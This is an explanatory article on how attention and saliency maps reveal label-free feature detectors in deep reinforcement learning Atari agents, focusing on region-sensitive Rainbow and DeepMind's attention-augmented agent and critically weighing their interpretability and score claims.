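# Feature detectors that emerge without labels in deep reinforcement learning agents

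## How a Q-learning agent sees a game, and what counts as a feature detector

A deep reinforcement learning agent is a neural network that learns a task, often a video game, by trial and error, guided by a score. A feature detector in such an agent is a unit (a neuron, a channel of a convolutional layer, an attention map) that responds to one kind of game element, such as the player's own sprite or an approaching enemy, and to little else. The network isn't given labels for these elements, so if detectors form, it is probably because they help the network predict reward. *Learn to Interpret Atari Agents* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2018), the best-known report of such detectors, presents an agent with two attention maps and describes one as tracking the player's character. Judging that description requires knowing how the agent turns a screen into an action.

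### From reward to Q-values

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives an observation, picks an action, and gets back a reward and the next observation. It repeats this millions of times. It aims for a high return, which is the sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how much less. At γ = 0.99, a point 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point today. The agent gets no other instruction. Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017) point out in *Rainbow* that nobody tells the agent which action would have been best.

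The Q-value Q(s, a) is the return the agent expects if it takes action a in state s. With accurate Q-values, playing well is easy, since the agent only has to take the action with the highest one. Q-learning gets them by correcting each estimate in the light of what happens one step later:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and α is the learning rate, which limits how much a single experience changes the estimate. Suppose the agent's estimate for "move up" is 2.0. It moves up, earns a reward of 1, and arrives at a screen where its best action has a Q-value of 3.0. With γ = 0.99, the new experience gives a value of 1 + 0.99 × 3.0 = 3.97, which is 1.97 higher than the old estimate. With α = 0.1, the agent raises its estimate by a tenth of that gap, to 2.197.

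The estimate would have risen even without the reward, because 0.99 × 3.0 = 2.97, which is more than 2.0. Over many games, updates like this carry value backwards from the moment of scoring to the frames that lead up to it. An enemy changes the expected return well before it touches the player, so training can favour detectors that respond to the enemy while it is still some way off.

A deep Q-network (DQN) computes Q-values from the screen, because a table would need a row for every possible screen, which is impractical for an Atari game. Training adjusts the network's parameters to shrink the square of the error in the brackets above (1.97², or about 3.9, in the example), using random samples from a memory of the last million transitions. The correction starts at the Q-value of the action taken and passes back through every layer to the filters that read the pixels, and in a plain DQN it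 is the only signal that shapes those filters.

Rainbow adds six improvements to this scheme: a correction for overestimated Q-values, more frequent replay of transitions with large errors, targets that include rewards from several steps, a prediction of the whole distribution of returns, noise in the layers to drive exploration, and separate streams for the value of a state and the advantage of each action. Both streams take their input from one shared encoder.

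### One screen through the encoder

Preprocessing usually converts each frame to greyscale and shrinks it to 84 by 84 pixels. The network receives the latest four frames as a stack, because a single frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. Since the frames are grey, a unit can distinguish Pac-Man ghosts by colour only if their colours convert to different shades of grey.

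Three convolutional layers follow. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters over its input and records, at each stop, how strongly each filter responds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still gives the standard Atari network in this form:

| Stage | Filters | Step between stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | none | none | 84 × 84 pixels, 4 frames |
| First convolution | 32, each 8 × 8 | 4 | 20 × 20 cells, 32 numbers each |
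| Second convolution | 64, each 4 × 4 | 2 | 9 × 9 cells, 64 numbers each |
| Third convolution | 64, each 3 × 3 | 1 | 7 × 7 cells, 64 numbers each |
| Fully connected layer | none | none | 512 numbers |
| Output | none | none | one Q-value per action |

The grid sizes follow from the filter sizes and steps. A filter 8 pixels wide that moves 4 pixels at a time has (84 − 8)/4 + 1 = 20 positions across the screen, and the same formula gives 9 and then 7 for the later layers. After each convolution, the network sets negative numbers to zero.

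The third convolution produces the feature map, which has 49 cells, each holding a vector of 64 numbers, or 3,136 numbers in all. Its layout still matches the screen, so the top-left cell summarises the top-left of the picture. Each cell draws on a patch of pixels, its receptive field, that overlaps its neighbours' patches. A cell's position therefore carries information about where something is, and its 64 numbers about what is there. Each of the 64 numbers comes from one filter, which the layer applies identically in every cell. The 49 responses of one filter are called a channel. A filter that responds to a ghost in one corner of the maze will respond to the same arrangement of pixels in any other corner, apart from effects at the edges.

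The fully connected layer has a separate weight for each pairing of its 3,136 inputs and 512 outputs, about 1.6 million in total, so it can combine a response at the top of the screen with another at the bottom. Its neurons therefore no longer correspond to particular places on the screen. A neuron might respond to a ghost near the player, or to a pattern that people have no word for.

### Attention maps and saliency maps

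An attention module sits between the feature map and the layers that output Q-values. It computes one weight per cell from the feature map, then multiplies the 64 numbers in each cell by that cell's weight. The grid of 49 weights is the attention map. The parameters that produce the weights stay fixed after training, but the weights change with each new stack of frames.

Some designs scale the weights with a softmax, which makes all 49 add up to one. Equal weighting would then give each cell about 0.02, and raising one cell's weight means lowering others. Other designs use a sigmoid, which sets each weight between 0 and 1 independently of the rest, so the map can leave the whole screen bright. Some designs keep the weighted vectors in their grid, as Yang and colleagues did in region-sensitive Rainbow. Others add them up into a single vector, which loses the location of each response unless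 the vectors themselves encode it. Research on this approach continues. *Pay Attention to What and Where?* (2025) reports tests of an attention mask inside a fast version of Rainbow on 57 Atari games.

A saliency map, shown as a bright patch over a darkened screen, is a measurement that a researcher makes on a network from outside. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) describes three ways to make one. The gradient method calculates how much the network's output would change for a tiny change in each pixel. The perturbation method, which *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) introduced for these agents, blurs one small region at a time and records how much the output changes. The object method finds a sprite by matching it to a template, masks it, and compares the Q-values before and after.

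Removing an agent's attention map would change the numbers its later layers receive and might well change its actions, whereas removing a saliency map would not affect the game. Attention maps therefore have an advantage as evidence, because they show a weighting that the network applied. *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (2019) claims, based on such a comparison, that attention maps allow a more comprehensive analysis of the information behind an agent's policy. Atrey and colleagues stress a weakness of saliency maps: a blurred or masked screen is often one that the game could never produce, and a network's output on such a screen may mean little.

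The terms "saliency" and "attention" overlap in the literature. *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (2019) calls the weights that an attention layer computes during play "saliency maps", and Atrey and colleagues list attention as a fourth type of saliency. Some images also combine the two methods. Most published images of region-sensitive Rainbow show the gradient of the highest attention score with respect to the pixels, which makes them saliency maps of an attention map.

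### What "unsupervised" means here

Researchers call detectors of this kind unsupervised because nobody labels the objects. No file lists the position of the player's car, and no part of the training error measures whether a map has found it. Yang and colleagues say the agent needs no supervision for their attention maps apart from the game rewards. Those rewards drive every change to the network, so they still guide what it learns. They also differ from the score on the screen. In the training of region-sensitive Rainbow, as in much Atari work, the program clips each reward to between −1 and 1. An enemy worth 200 points and one worth 10 therefore bring the same reward, and the difference in points gives the network no reason to separate them.

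Attention learned only from reward differs from attention that has its own training target. *Self-Supervised Attention-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Khetarpal and Precup, 2021) describes an agent with the second kind. A network takes two frames from the same game, a source and a target, and reconstructs the target. It can use background features from the source, but it must take whatever its mask marks as foreground from the target. A penalty on the mask's size keeps the network from marking everything as foreground. The smallest mask that still allows a good reconstruction covers what differs between the frames, which in an Atari game is mostly moving sprites. The agent multiplies its feature map by this mask, and its total error is the sum of the reinforcement learning and reconstruction errors.

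A mask of this sort can find sprites with no reward at all. Wu and colleagues trained one on frames from random play of three games, then used it unchanged in agents that learned each game from scratch. They also trained the same kind of mask by reward alone, which they call top-down attention. On four games, with scores averaged over five training runs, the self-supervised version beat both the top-down version and an agent with no mask. The top-down version sometimes beat the agent with no mask and sometimes did worse. They attribute this to top-down attention's dependence on the particular task. That dependence makes the top-down version the relevant case for studying what reward alone can produce, since a sprite-shaped mask in the self-supervised agent is evidence about the reconstruction task.

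Other agents never have to find the objects themselves. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) run a separate object detector on each frame and erase everything outside the boxes it draws. Some versions go further and replace each object with a plain white box, or put each class of object on its own plane, so that one input channel contains only ghosts. Despite the word "attention" in the title, this selection happens before the agent's network processes the input, so the ghost channel is supplied by the designer rather than learned by the agent.

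### Three claims in one sentence

Saying that an agent has a player detector means claiming that a unit responds selectively to the player's sprite, that it keeps doing so over time, and that the agent uses the response when it acts. A researcher can establish any one of these claims and still be wrong about the others.

Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour, in 11 of the papers, that rested on saliency maps. All 46 took bright regions of the map to show what the agent was focusing on, and 40 used this to explain its behaviour. Only three had additional or more direct experimental evidence. One claim was that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy, and Atrey and colleagues could not think of an observation that would count against it. They recommend stating such claims in a fixed form, each step of which could be wrong: certain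 objects are salient, therefore the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour.

A unit is selective for an object if it responds to that object and ignores other things. Pictures that show the unit's activation as a bright patch over the player are not enough to establish this. In Space Invaders, the player's cannon never leaves the bottom of the screen, so a unit that responded to that region regardless of its contents would look like a cannon detector in every image that shows the cannon. Testing for selectivity also requires frames where the object is absent or something else occupies its usual place. Researchers can use object labels for this test, and the detector still counts as unsupervised if the labels played no part in training.

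A unit is consistent if it responds to the same kind of element throughout a stretch of play. A map might follow the player's car for most of a race and then drift to the scoreboard near the end, and a few selected frames could hide the drift. A map can also move between objects in a regular way, always to whichever matters most at the time, which is roughly how Yang and colleagues describe the second of their two maps. Such a map would not be a detector of one kind of element. To tell these cases apart, researchers need unbroken sequences of frames that include the stages where the game's appearance or demands change.

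Use is the hardest of the three to show, because a network can compute something that doesn't affect its output. Even a perfectly selective unit has little or no effect on play if the layers after it give its output a weight near zero. Attention maps don't show use either. A high weight means that a cell's vector reaches the later layers at greater strength, but those layers may still not use it.

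Blüml and colleagues trained a Pong agent on a list of object properties that included the ball's position. No detector inside a network could be more selective or more consistent than that input. The agent won by the maximum of 21 points. When they changed the game so that the opponent's paddle stopped moving whenever the ball travelled towards the agent, the same agent lost by 21. An agent trained on ordinary grey frames went from winning by 21 points to losing by about 4. They favour the explanation that both agents had learned to position their paddle by following the opponent's paddle, which normally moves with the ball. The change should have had little effect on an agent that followed the ball itself.

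Agents that saw only the cut-out objects, with the background erased, kept 20 of their 21 points, though with more abstract masks the average fell to between 8 and 12. Blüml and colleagues did not find the same protection in every game. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) similarly concludes that object-based inputs in general help mainly when a game's appearance changes, and that agents that have them still take shortcuts when its dynamics change.

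## Two attention maps inside a Q-network: region-sensitive Rainbow

*Deep Attention Recurrent Q-Network* (Sorokin, Seleznev and colleagues, 2015), a forerunner of region-sensitive Rainbow, added a memory and a single attention map to a DQN. The agent receives one frame at a time. A small network scores the 49 cells of the feature map, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. The agent then adds up the weighted vectors, and the memory and Q-values depend on the screen only through the resulting vector. The agent scored well above a plain DQN on Seaquest (7,263 points against 1,284) and Gopher (5,356 against 1,976). On Breakout it scored 11 points against 241, though an agent with a memory and no attention also fell to 72. In pictures from Seaquest, the map lies mostly on the oxygen gauge at first and moves to the submarine as the submarine surfaces, so one map covers different elements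 at different times.

Yang and colleagues built their agent on Rainbow, which has no memory of this kind. They changed the attention so that the agent computes more than one map and keeps the weighted vectors in their grid instead of summing them.

### The module, step by step

The region-sensitive module takes in the feature map I, a grid of 49 vectors of 64 numbers each, and outputs a grid of the same size.

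1. It divides each cell's vector by the vector's own length, so that all of them have length 1. A faint pattern of responses then counts the same as a strong one with the same proportions.
2. It passes each vector through a 1 × 1 convolution with 512 filters. A filter of this size combines the numbers within one cell and takes nothing from the cells around it.
3. A second 1 × 1 convolution reduces the 512 numbers in each cell to N scores, one for each map. Yang and colleagues set N to 2 for their analysis.
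4. A softmax or a sigmoid turns each grid of scores into a grid of weights, P₁ to P_N. These are the attention maps.
5. The module multiplies the feature map by each grid of weights and adds up the results. The sum F goes to Rainbow's value and advantage streams.

In symbols, with ⊙ meaning that each weight multiplies all 64 numbers in its cell:

$$F_n = P_n \odot I, \qquad F = \sum_{n=1}^{N} F_n$$

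The two convolutions add only 34,306 parameters to a network of about 1.7 million. The first has 512 × (64 + 1) = 33,280 and the second has 2 × (512 + 1) = 1,026. The network sizes listed in *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, which compares several such modules, differ by exactly 34,306. Extra capacity is therefore unlikely to explain any large change in score.

Because the filters are 1 × 1, a cell's score also depends only on what lies inside that cell's receptive field. The field is 8 pixels wide after the first layer, 8 + 3 × 4 = 20 after the second, and 20 + 2 × 8 = 36 after the third. The final 36 × 36 field spans 43% of the screen's width, so the field of a cell over the player's car will often include a neighbouring car, but the field of a cell at the left edge does not reach the right edge. Distant cells affect each other's weights only through the softmax.

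### The Q-values depend only on the sum of the maps

Every map multiplies the same feature map, so for two maps the last step amounts to adding the weights first:

$$F = (P_1 + P_2) \odot I$$

The value and advantage streams receive only F from the module, so the two maps reach them only as a sum. Any two pairs of maps with the same sum therefore give exactly the same Q-values on that screen, and the same action. I derived this from the architecture, without an experiment to confirm it, and Yang and colleagues do not discuss it.

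Suppose a screen has four cells, which hold the player, an empty stretch of road, an enemy and some sky. If the first map is (0.8, 0.2, 0, 0) and the second is (0, 0, 0.9, 0.1), where the zeros stand for weights too small to matter, their sum is (0.8, 0.2, 0.9, 0.1). The sum is the same if both maps are (0.4, 0.1, 0.45, 0.05). Only the first case has one map for the player and another for the enemy, but the agent plays the same move in both cases, so we can't tell them apart by how well it plays.

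Yang and colleagues' figures could also exaggerate a division between the two maps. They show each map's "gaze", meaning the region to which it gives the highest importance. For example, the maps (0.42, 0.08, 0.40, 0.10) and (0.40, 0.10, 0.42, 0.08) are nearly identical, but the first has its gaze on the player and the second on the enemy.

The algebra holds for one screen at a time. Across many screens, two different softmax maps can produce combined weights that two copies of one map can't. Suppose a single map gives equal scores to the player and every enemy, and negligible scores to everything else. With one enemy on the screen, two copies of this map give the player a total weight of 1. With four enemies, the player's total drops to 0.4, because each copy splits its weight among five cells. If one map instead scores only the player highly and the other scores only enemies highly, the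 player keeps a weight of 1 however many enemies appear. This steady signal from the player's cell might make the later layers' task easier, in which case training would tend to favour separate maps. A sigmoid removes this advantage, since a high weight in one cell doesn't reduce the weights of the others.

### How training can drive the maps apart

Whether the maps separate depends on the corrections they get during training, which follow from the same equations. Let u_i be the rate at which the error falls as a map's weight on cell i rises. The error depends on that weight only through the sum over maps, so u_i is the same for every map. A map that already follows the enemy therefore gets the same correction at its output for the enemy's cell as a map that ignores the enemy.

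The corrections then pass back through the softmax, and there the maps' existing weights matter. The push on the score that map n gives to cell i is proportional to

$$P_{n,i}\,(u_i - \bar{u}_n), \qquad \bar{u}_n = \sum_j P_{n,j}\,u_j$$

The second term in the brackets is the average usefulness of the cells, weighted by the current map. A cell's score rises if the cell is more useful than that average, and the size of the change is proportional to the cell's current weight.

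In the four-cell example, if more weight on the player or the enemy would help equally (u = 1) and more weight on the road or the sky would not help (u = 0), the map (0.8, 0.2, 0, 0) has a weighted average u of 0.8. Its score for the player gets a push of 0.8 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.16. Its score for the enemy gets 0 × (1 − 0.8) = 0, although the enemy is just as useful. The map (0, 0, 0.9, 0.1) gets a push of 0.09 towards the enemy and none towards the player. Each map therefore concentrates more on its own target and does not move towards the other's.

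If the two filters of the last convolution started with identical weights, they would get identical corrections and their maps would never differ. Random initial weights prevent this, and the softmax can then widen a small difference. A map with attention weights of 0.3 on the player, 0.2 on the enemy and the rest on useless cells gets pushes of 0.15 and 0.10, so the gap in favour of the player grows. In a map with the two weights reversed, the gap grows in favour of the enemy.

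But this doesn't guarantee specialisation. If both maps start with more weight on the player, both will shift further towards it. A large difference in usefulness can also override the starting weights. Suppose u is 1 for the player and 0.2 for the enemy, and a map starts with a weight of 0.2 on the player and 0.3 on the enemy. Its weighted average of u is 0.26, so its score for the player rises by 0.148 and its score for the enemy falls by 0.018, which turns the map towards the player even though it started with more weight on the enemy.

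Usefulness also changes during training. Once the two maps together give the player enough weight, adding more stops helping, and u for the player's cell falls for both. The corrections change filters that serve every cell on every screen, rather than single scores. Because the two maps share the 512 filters of the first convolution, a change that improves one map can disturb the other. The training error doesn't penalise the two maps for being alike, though a designer could add a term that does. For networks with several attention modules, *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* instead suggests a term to keep the modules' maps similar.

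With a sigmoid, the gradient on a cell's score is proportional to P(1 − P)u, and raising one cell's weight does not lower the others'. If a map puts 0.6 on the player and 0.4 on the enemy, and both are equally useful, both scores get a gradient of 0.24u and the gap between them does not grow. At 0.7 and 0.4, the gradients are 0.21u and 0.24u, so the gap shrinks. On this reasoning, two sigmoid maps should specialise in different parts of the screen less often than two softmax maps do. Yang and colleagues used a sigmoid in Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest and a softmax in their other games, so the two could be compared, but all three of their case studies are of softmax games.

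### What the two maps followed in three games

The first case study is Enduro, a race that lasts several days. Each day the player has to pass a set number of cars, and passing more earns nothing. Yang and colleagues report that one map's gaze stays on the player's car for most of the race, and they call this map the player tracker. It also covers the closest cars ahead, as expected from a receptive field of this size. The other map's gaze moves between the near, middle and far parts of the track, and nearly always settles on places that contain cars.

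At certain stages of the race, this second map highlights regions other than the cars. When 13 cars remain to be passed, it shifts to the board at the bottom of the screen that counts them down. Shortly before a new day begins, it highlights a patch of mountains and sky whose appearance marks the dawn, and the agent accelerates although no reward is available yet. Yang and colleagues describe the mountains as orange, but the agent's input is grey, so only brightness and shape can have mattered. In smog, which hides the more distant cars, the map shifts to the empty fields beside the track.

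The player tracker also has an exception, although Yang and colleagues write that it follows the player's car at all times. By their own account, when the agent has passed enough cars, flags replace the number on the board and no more rewards come until the next day. The agent then stops playing, and both gazes rest on the flags.

They describe the agent near the end of a day as counting down and celebrating in advance. A simpler account is that the network predicts return. When few cars are left to pass, few rewards are left to collect that day. The flags mean that no rewards are available, and dawn means that they will soon be available again. All three regions therefore help predict the value of the current screen. These regions need not affect the choice of action, because Rainbow's value stream adds the same amount to every action's Q-value. That would fit with their never having seen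 a collision while the second map was focused on the board, though they caution that the game's determinism may be the reason.

In smog, the agent occasionally hits other cars, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the second map no longer tracking the cars ahead. But the map also shifts away from the cars during the countdown, when the agent does not crash, and this weakens their explanation. Smog removes the cars from the input of the whole network, so it could cause both the shift in attention and the collisions.

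In Ms. Pac-Man, one gaze stays on the player's character throughout, while the other moves among several kinds of target. The second gaze lands on two ghosts in a far corner while the character collects pellets elsewhere, on three vulnerable ghosts during a chase, and on a cherry that has just appeared. When only one pellet is left, the second gaze stays on it for the character's whole approach. At one point a red ghost covers the pellet, so the gaze could be on either one.

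The maze also has tunnels that lead off one side of the screen and back in on the other. As the character enters a tunnel, the second gaze is on the exit at the far side. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent plans ahead, but the module's structure is evidence against that reading, at least for the map itself. The exit's score comes from a patch of 36 × 36 pixels at one edge of the screen, so with the character still at the opposite edge, the score is the same as it would be if the character were anywhere else outside the patch. The exit's weight can still rise at that moment, because the softmax gives it more when the scores of other cells fall. The same problem applies to the last pellet, because a cell's score can reflect that a pellet is alone in its patch, but not that the rest of the maze is empty. If the agent does plan, the planning has to happen in the layers after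 the module, which receive the whole grid.

In Frostbite, the player builds an igloo by jumping on floating ice. One gaze again follows the player's character. The other is usually on the white ice block that the character will jump to next. It sometimes moves to the unfinished igloo in the top right corner, more noticeably as the igloo nears completion. When the igloo is ready and the character has to get past a bear to reach it, this second gaze follows the bear.

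Across the three games, one map may be a player detector. The other changes its target with the stage of the game, so it does not count as a feature detector. Yang and colleagues call it a generic object detector in Frostbite. A fixed scoring function can shift targets this way if it ranks many kinds of patch, because the map then highlights whichever patch on the current screen ranks highest.

The evidence consists of 21 still frames that Yang and colleagues chose as illustrations, nine each from Enduro and Ms. Pac-Man and three from Frostbite. They give no counts to support "nearly always". They also don't report a second training run, so another seed might produce a different division or none. The player tracker is the right-hand map in all three games. Because the equations treat the two maps alike, it would fall on the same side in all three about one time in four by chance, though the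 layout of the figures could also explain the match. The paper's wording became more cautious too, as the January 2019 revision dropped a sentence on specialised feature detectors that was in the abstract of the first version, from December 2018.

### The scores

Yang and colleagues also claim that the module improves play. A later revision of the paper compares region-sensitive Rainbow on eight games with Rainbow's published scores and with their own re-implementation of Rainbow.

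| Game | Weights from | Published Rainbow | Re-implemented Rainbow | Region-sensitive Rainbow | Gain over re-implementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | softmax | 16,850 | 17,657 | 26,722 | 51% |
| Breakout | sigmoid | 418 | 371 | 434 | 17% |
| Enduro | softmax | 2,126 | 2,284 | 2,329 | 2% |
| Frostbite | softmax | 9,591 | 11,298 | 12,902 | 14% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | softmax | 5,380 | 6,686 | 7,219 | 8% |
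| Pong | softmax | 20.9 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 0% |
| Seaquest | sigmoid | 15,899 | 73,601 | 245,307 | 233% |
| Space Invaders | sigmoid | 18,789 | 3,001 | 19,670 | 555% |

The largest gain, on Space Invaders, is the least informative because it is measured against a re-implemented Rainbow that reached less than a sixth of the published score. Against the published score, the gain is 5%. On Seaquest, the re-implementation scored 4.6 times as much as the original. These differences between two versions of what should be the same agent are larger than most of the gains in the table. The result on Beam Rider has better support, because the two versions of Rainbow roughly agree there and the new agent scores well above both.

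It is also unclear how much luck went into each score. During the 50 million steps of training, the program tested the agent every 100,000 steps and kept the snapshot with the best average over ten games, so it picked one of about 500. This practice was normal, and Hessel and colleagues also reported their best snapshot. The final score averages 600 new games, 200 for each of three seeds. The seeds vary only the test games, so the average measures how good one snapshot is but gives little indication of what a second training run would yield.

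Yang and colleagues chose between softmax and sigmoid separately for each game, which gave the new agent a further advantage because plain Rainbow has no such setting. The table does not show what the other choice would have scored. The two can differ greatly at the start of training. Two softmax maps have a total weight of 2 spread over 49 cells, which shrinks the feature map about 25-fold on average. Two sigmoid maps with scores near zero give each cell a weight of about 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which leaves the feature map almost unchanged. An experiment in *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* on a similar module suggests that the effect depends on the game. Forcing the weights to add up to one cut the average score on Ms. Pac-Man from 5,421 to 3,409 and on Seaquest from 2,440 to 1,161. It made almost no difference on Beam Rider and raised the score on Space Invaders from 9,359 to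 11,206, though scores on Space Invaders varied enormously.

According to the January 2019 abstract, the agent also reaches the state of the art with a quarter of the usual training frames. It trained for 50 million steps, or 100 million on Frostbite, while the published Rainbow scores come from 200 million frames. But the agent repeats each action for four frames. If a step means one decision, 50 million steps are 200 million frames, and there is no saving. This ambiguity doesn't affect the comparison with the re-implemented Rainbow, because both agents trained for the same number of steps.

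Even a reliable gain in score would be weak evidence that the two maps specialise, because two identical maps with the same sum would earn the same score. A single-map version trained in the same way would show whether the second map contributes anything, but the score table does not include one.

### Later tests of the module

A team at Samsung's AI centre in Moscow rebuilt the module within a few months and reported the results in *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*. They trained it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an actor-critic method, instead of Rainbow, so their result is not a strict replication. They trained five agents with different seeds on each of six games and tested each agent 8,192 times. The module brought no clear benefit. It matched the plain network on Enduro (3,851 against 3,808) and Breakout (605 against 618). Its averages were lower on Ms. Pac-Man,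 Seaquest and Space Invaders, though by less than the spread of the scores. On Beam Rider, where the evidence for a gain under Rainbow was strongest, it scored 583 against the plain network's 6,949.

The cause of that collapse is unknown. Removing the padding at the edges of the convolutions brought the score only to 823. The team's own module, which occupies the same place in the network, scored 6,634 on Beam Rider and 6,584 when its weights were forced to add up to one, so normalised weights alone don't explain the collapse. The rebuilt module also differs from theirs in other ways, such as rescaling each vector to length 1, and the team did not test these differences separately. Their result shows that region-sensitive Rainbow's gains need not carry over to another learning algorithm.

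The same team compared their agents' maps with recordings of where people looked while playing. At the points where people looked, the region-sensitive agent's maps were on average 0.92 to 1.78 standard deviations above their mean, depending on the game. On a stricter measure, which corrects for people's habit of looking at certain parts of the screen whatever is shown there, the maps scored between 0.55 and 0.68, where 0.5 is chance. These agents responded to some of what people find relevant. But the comparison combines each agent's maps into one, so it can't show whether one map followed the player and the other followed something else.

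Rainbow agents with attention have since gone back to a single map. In *Pay Attention to What and Where?*, Tien Pham and Angelo Cangelosi give their agent one softmax map, partly because they find that several maps make interpretation inconsistent. They point to another agent in which the map that highlights the player's character has a different number in different games. This objection is weak, because nothing makes separately trained agents number their maps alike. On 57 games, their agent's two summary scores were 944% and 157% of human level, against 922% and 140% for the version without attention. An ordinary convolutional network with attention reached 955% and 146%. Adding one map thus improved the scores only slightly, by much less than the largest gains that Yang and colleagues report for two.

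Pham and Cangelosi judged their maps by eye, as Yang and colleagues had done, and noted that there is no standard measure of interpretability. They described the maps as clear in all 57 games regardless of the agent's score, so a clear map does not indicate good play. However, some runs in which the agent got stuck doing nothing produced blurred maps. No later study appears to have trained region-sensitive Rainbow repeatedly and checked whether a player map and a roving map emerge each time.

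## Attention heads whose outputs are kept apart

Region-sensitive Rainbow adds up its maps before passing the result to later layers, so two specialised maps lead to the same action as two blended maps with the same sum. A designer can remove this ambiguity by having each attention head produce a short summary of the screen and passing the summaries on separately. *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, by Alex Mott, Daniel Zoran and colleagues at DeepMind, presents the most thoroughly analysed agent of this kind. It is an actor-critic agent rather than a DQN. It outputs a policy, which gives each action a probability, and an estimate of the current state's value.

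### From a query to an answer

The agent receives one colour frame of 210 × 160 pixels at a time. Two convolutional layers and a convolutional memory turn the frame into a feature map of 27 × 20 cells, with 128 numbers per cell. Eight of these numbers form the cell's key, which helps determine how much attention the cell gets. The other 120 form its value vector, which holds what the agent can learn from the cell. (This use of "value" has nothing to do with expected return.)

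A second memory sits at the top of the network and produces the policy and the value estimate. From the state of this memory at the previous step, a small network computes four queries, one for each head. A query is a list of numbers as long as a key. The head multiplies the query by each cell's key, number by number, and adds up the products to get the cell's score. A softmax over all 540 cells turns the scores into an attention map, and the head returns the weighted sum of the value vectors, called its answer:

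$$A^n_i = \frac{\exp(q^n \cdot K_i)}{\sum_j \exp(q^n \cdot K_j)}, \qquad a^n = \sum_i A^n_i\,V_i$$

Here n is the head, i and j are cells, and K and V are the key and value vectors. The top memory receives information from the four answers side by side, with the four queries, the previous action and the previous reward.

Because adding up the cells loses their locations, the agent appends 64 fixed numbers, the spatial basis, to each key and each value vector to mark the cell's position. Each number is the product of a vertical wave and a horizontal wave, for example

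$$\cos(\pi u i/h)\,\cos(\pi v j/w)$$

for row i and column j of a grid with h rows and w columns. With u = 1, the vertical wave falls steadily from 1 at the top of the screen to nearly −1 at the bottom, so it tells the rows apart. Waves with higher u separate neighbouring rows more sharply. Four even and four odd waves in each direction give 8 × 8 = 64 products.

With the spatial basis, a query has 8 numbers for content and 64 for position. If the position numbers are all zero, the head searches for a certain pattern anywhere, and the answer's position numbers encode where it was found. If the content numbers are all zero, the head attends to a certain place, and the answer contains information about what is there. Mott and colleagues call these "what" and "where" queries, and most queries can mix the two.

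Each of the four answers has 120 + 64 = 184 numbers, for a total of 736, about 1% of the 69,120 in the feature map. Nothing else about the current frame reaches the top memory.

### What blending two heads would cost

Suppose the player is in column 5 and an enemy is in column 15 of the same row. If one head puts all its weight on the player and another on the enemy, the first head's output describes the player at column 5 and the second's describes the enemy at column 15. If both heads split their weight equally between the two, both output the average of the two value vectors and the average of the two position codes. These averages would be the same if the player and the enemy swapped places, provided that the value vectors contain no information about position. The agent could not then tell from the outputs whether the enemy is to its left or its right.

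The corrections during training differ too. In region-sensitive Rainbow, the usefulness of extra weight on a cell is the same for every map. Here it is

$$u_{n,i} = -\frac{\partial E}{\partial a^n} \cdot V_i$$

where E is the training error. The derivative can differ between heads, because the layer that reads the answers has separate weights for each of them. If the later layers use the first answer to locate the player and the second to locate enemies, more weight on an enemy can reduce the error through the second head and increase it through the first. The heads can therefore be pushed apart even on a single screen.

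Keeping the heads' answers separate doesn't guarantee that the heads specialise, however. Two heads can return the same answer, which makes one redundant but doesn't stop the agent from working. A head can also change its target from step to step. The top memory receives the queries along with the answers, so it has information about what each head was selecting for, and the heads don't need fixed roles. These points follow from the equations, and Mott and colleagues did not test them directly.

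### What the four heads followed

In most games, the attention maps cover the player, enemies, power-ups and the score, which Mott and colleagues consider important for estimating value. Mott and colleagues show three of the four heads in a ten-frame sequence from Enduro. One scans the horizon and then tracks the cars that appear there. Another attends to the road just ahead of the player's car. The third isn't a feature detector in the strict sense, because it mostly follows two different kinds of element, the player's car and the score.

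Mott and colleagues split each head's score for every cell into a "what" part and a "where" part to see whether content or position drives the head. The "where" part was larger in most cells for the head that attends to the road, while the "what" part was larger in most cells for the head that attends to the player's car and the score. The head that scans the horizon was mixed at first, but the "what" part became the larger one once the head had detected a car.

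The colours can mislead because a softmax depends only on differences between cells' scores. For example, if two cells have "what" scores of 2 and 0 and "where" scores of 1 and 1, only the "what" scores determine which cell gets more attention, yet the second cell is blue because 0 is less than 1. Adding 3 to both "what" scores would turn both cells red without changing the attention map. Comparing how much each part varies across the screen would avoid this problem.

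Some bright spots contain no object. In Space Invaders, attention rests on points to either side of the player's ship, and the agent moves away when a bullet crosses one of them. In Breakout, attention is spread out around the ball until the ball passes a certain point. Attention then narrows to a spot on the ball's path, and the agent moves towards the ball when it reaches that spot. Mott and colleagues call these spots tripwires. There is often no object under them by which to label the head, even though the head may be useful to the agent.

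In Ms. Pac-Man and Alien, attention runs along the corridors that lead away from the player, and Mott and colleagues interpret this as planning. They also observed that when the scan reaches a ghost, the agent scans or takes another path. Planning is harder to infer from attention in region-sensitive Rainbow, because each cell's score depends only on its own patch of the screen. This is less of a problem for Mott and colleagues' agent, because its queries come from a memory that has received the answers to earlier queries. The agent could in principle examine a route one stretch at a time, but attention that runs ahead of the player could also be a learned habit that doesn't involve comparing routes.

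Mott and colleagues also claim that one head mainly affects the policy and another the value estimate. They made saliency maps of both outputs by blurring a Ms. Pac-Man frame. The policy was most sensitive to the area around the player and the value estimate to paths further ahead, and each area matched the map of a different head. In a network without attention, the value estimate depended mostly on the score display.

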